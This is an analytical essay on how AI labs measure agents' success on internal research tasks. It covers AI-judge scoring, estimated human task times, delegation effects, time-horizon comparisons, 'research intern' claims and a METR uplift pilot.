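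In 2026, OpenAI published two reports measuring AI agents on its researchers' own work. *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September and covered January to July, and a second report with the same main title followed in November. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

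### How OpenAI scored the tasks

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent as a classifier to judge whether other agents had done what researchers asked. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, as a proxy for difficulty.

Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

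The November figures count only success without intervention, and use an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

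An AI judge can overstate success. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. OpenAI's classifier had an advantage over that judge because it counted only tasks with a known outcome, but leaving out the others can make the reported success rate too high or too low. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 30 have an uncertain outcome, and agents succeed on 32 of the remaining 70. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

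### A person nobody timed

The reference human in these figures is hypothetical. OpenAI describes the September difficulty bands only by how long "a human" would take. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, another OpenAI study of its coding agent, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, refers to "an experienced human". Neither description specifies how well this person knows the project.

The invented bug takes the maintainer 30 minutes and the contractor six hours. If an agent fixes it, the success could therefore count towards the shortest tasks or towards the 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, depending on which person the estimator had in mind.

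The estimates may also be wrong for any particular person. When METR used an AI model to estimate the hours behind six NanoGPT records, the total was 37% too low. If OpenAI's estimates were too low by the same proportion, tasks in the two-to-four-hour band would take a person 3.2 to 6.3 hours, and the agents would be more capable than they look. If the estimates were too high, the agents would be less capable than they look.

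Fortune (2026) mistook these hours for the agents' running time, saying the September result covered tasks "that took agents between four and eight hours".

### What researchers choose to delegate

The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, which may not resemble the rest of their work. Researchers who know an agent's weaknesses will keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, which raises the rate. Similarly, some developers in METR's follow-up experiment said that when they used agents, they attempted different types of tasks that suited AI.

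The success rate could also rise over time without any improvement in the agents if researchers got better at choosing which tasks to delegate. For example, suppose researchers delegate only the two kinds of work above, and agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on code-writing tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%.

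But delegation can also lower the rate. A researcher who trusts agents more may give them harder tasks, or have them try ideas that are unlikely to work and that nobody would have spent an afternoon on. In the same illustration, if agents improve by ten percentage points on both kinds of work but monitoring falls from two-fifths of the tasks to one-fifth, the overall rate still falls from 47% to 46%.

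Both changes seem to have happened at OpenAI. OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents to monitor runs, a task they later did well on, had grown notably between January and August. It also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. In November, OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may have affected the trend, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't show that the agents' ability doubled.

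High-level planning remained a very small part of what agents produced. An agent could score 100% on the tasks it was given while people still made nearly all the decisions about what to research.

Anthropic has tried to measure the share of all its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, a measure that depends less on what researchers choose to delegate. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with each task weighted by human working time. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is an easier standard to meet than success without intervention. Claude also supplied some of the ratings, so this measure too relies partly on an AI's judgement.

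### Why company horizons look so short

The writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that such results contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam converted OpenAI's and Google's internal results into 80% time horizons, then used the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate the horizons METR's method would give. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal results and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

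Naam also compared both companies with the strongest models available on 1 September, whose estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must have been about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the matched benchmark horizons were between six and seven hours. The forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times the internal horizons.

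The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although agents are automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

OpenAI's published success rates give a rough check on Naam's 12-minute figure. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands and fitting METR's success curve to October's rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's, but it is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If agents had succeeded on 48% of the shorter tasks instead of 46%, it would be 26 minutes.

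The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, about 12 times the 2.2 hours estimated here. The gap is much wider at 80% because success on OpenAI's internal tasks falls slowly as the tasks get longer. Agents fail fairly often even on short tasks but still complete about a third of the long ones. Errors in the estimated human times would contribute to this pattern by putting some long tasks in the short bands and some short tasks in the long ones.

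Growth also looks different at the two success rates. The same calculation for March gives horizons of about 51 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had grown only about 1.3-fold. Naam uses the 80% figures to argue that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. At 50%, the internal trend is still slower than METR's, but not dramatically.

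### Objections to Naam's comparison

One of three objections from critics that Naam lists in an addendum is that the ECI may not be the best measure. Converting an index of many benchmarks into hours of human work adds another source of error, and METR's own horizons for the strongest models were already uncertain by a factor of two or more. Hong also found that even the two models with the highest ECI scores fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, which suggests that a high score doesn't guarantee good performance on real work.

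Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the best models from any company. It doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41 well, because those compare each company's results with estimates for the same models. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for its models.

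The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. People have completed most of the tasks on a typical benchmark, or the evaluator has at least checked that they are possible. But a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to get a result from data that don't contain it. Other tasks are possible only after a clarifying question, which a human colleague would also ask. An agent that needs the answer presumably fails on OpenAI's November measure.

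The next table shows how much this could matter if a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks is impossible at every length, with the same curve fitted to the remaining tasks. The last column compares the 80% horizon with a benchmark-based estimate of 6.6 hours, which is 33 times Naam's 12 minutes.

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 min | 24 times |
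| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 min | 15 times |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 min | 9 times |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 min | 5 times |

Nobody has published the real share. If it were above 20%, no agent, however capable, could reach 80% success on the full set of tasks at any task length. A stricter success standard has a similar effect. If only about half of the changes that pass automatic tests are mergeable, as METR's review of AI-written code suggested, an agent that passed every test would have a merge rate of about 50%, and so no 80% horizon.

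Context could explain another large part of the gap if OpenAI's estimates, unlike METR's, refer to someone who knows the project. Contractors lost about 80 minutes on METR's own issues. Adding that time to a 16-minute task makes it six times as long and reduces the gap at 80% from 24 times to about 4. The gap at 50% only falls from 12 times to about 8, because 80 minutes adds proportionally less to a 2.2-hour task.

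With both adjustments, assuming 20% of the tasks are impossible, the gap is a factor of about 3 at 80% and 5 at 50%. Stricter standards, messier work and errors in METR's own horizons could plausibly explain a gap of that size. But the adjustments use invented or borrowed numbers, and the context adjustment would be a mistake if OpenAI's estimates already assumed a newcomer.

The effect of task selection is harder to quantify. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to score them, which makes horizons longer on benchmarks than on ordinary work. If researchers also keep the tasks least suited to agents for themselves, agents would do even worse on a random sample of research work than on the tasks they are given, and the true gap would be larger. The gap would be smaller if researchers mostly give agents tasks that are unlikely to succeed.

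Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can reliably do inside a company. Kwa and colleagues allowed for such errors, noting that their long-run forecast would hold even if their absolute figures were off by a factor of 10. Naam's comparison is weaker evidence that METR has overestimated what agents can do on METR's own tasks, because it changes the reference human, the tasks and the standard for success at once.

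### Interns and entry-level researchers

Companies also use job titles as benchmarks for AI systems. In autumn 2025, according to The Information, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki predicted that by the following September the company would have AI systems able to do AI research "on the level of a research intern". In the September 2026 report, OpenAI said it had reached this goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

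The person in that definition is a skilled researcher, not an intern. OpenAI didn't report giving the same tasks to interns, and an agent could meet the definition while doing worse or better than an intern would. A typical intern might fail at a task that a skilled researcher finishes in three days, or might take two weeks to do it.

The definition also omits how often the agent has to succeed and how much direction it may receive. If it needs detailed instructions every hour, the person directing it is doing much of an intern's job. OpenAI reports success rates only for tasks estimated to take a human up to eight hours. Extending the October curve to a task of 24 hours, or three working days, gives a success rate of about 17% without intervention. The agent would presumably do better with help, but few managers would consider an intern ready for the work if they finished one assignment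 in six.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment. The objection would matter less if the original announcement had included a task list and a required success rate, since outsiders could then have judged the result themselves.

According to METR, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that 4 of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of further work on its scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions and manages its work.

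With 18 respondents, one person changing their mind moves the result by almost six percentage points. Respondents could also have understood the question very differently. For example, "replace" might mean doing every part of the job, or doing enough of it that the team wouldn't need to hire someone. An entry-level researcher at a leading AI company may be far more capable than most people who start research jobs elsewhere. The question doesn't specify a success rate, cost or amount of supervision.

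The three months make the comparison uneven. An entry-level researcher would also spend them learning the company's code, tools and priorities, and may be much more useful at the end than on the first day. If respondents compared the improved system with a new recruit, they gave only the AI time to learn the context. METR considers such survey results useful but hard to interpret as a measure of how much AI speeds up research.

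In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI. For a team of ten to maintain its output after losing four people, the remaining six would each need to be about 1.7 times as productive with agents as without them, assuming all ten contribute equally. The implied gain is smaller if respondents imagined losing their least productive colleagues. The answers also concern people working with agents, so they don't show that agents alone could do the work of four researchers.

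### A person with an older model as the reference

Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud ran a pilot for METR in November 2026 with a much more concrete reference human, a person using Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR found that people using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speedup.

Because everyone had the same task, participants could not give agents only the work that suited the agents, as OpenAI's researchers can. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should differ in skill only by chance, though chance can matter a good deal in a pilot. METR measured the time people spent, so the result doesn't depend on an estimate of how long a hypothetical researcher would need.

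The pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast as working unaided (1.5 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 slowed them as much as early-2025 tools slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast (1.8 ÷ 1.19). METR would need a group without AI to tell these cases apart, and would again face the problem of finding willing participants.

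There was also no comparison with an agent working alone. If Fable 5 could reach the same result with no human help after the first prompt, the 4.4 hours would mostly measure how long people kept working when their help wasn't needed. In its earlier note on expenditure horizons, METR recommended estimating separate curves for people, agents, and people assisted by agents. It expected assisted people to do best if they used AI efficiently, but pointed to its 2025 trial as evidence that they may not.

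The 1.8 also comes from a single optimisation task, the kind of work current agents do best. It could be much lower for choosing an experiment or interpreting an ambiguous result, where OpenAI researchers still complained about agents' judgement.

The reference human in this design also changes with each new comparison, so a speedup over people using Opus 4.6 can't be compared directly with a later speedup over people using Fable 5. METR could link the two by multiplying them, but only if the people and tasks were similar and Fable 5 was set up the same way both times.
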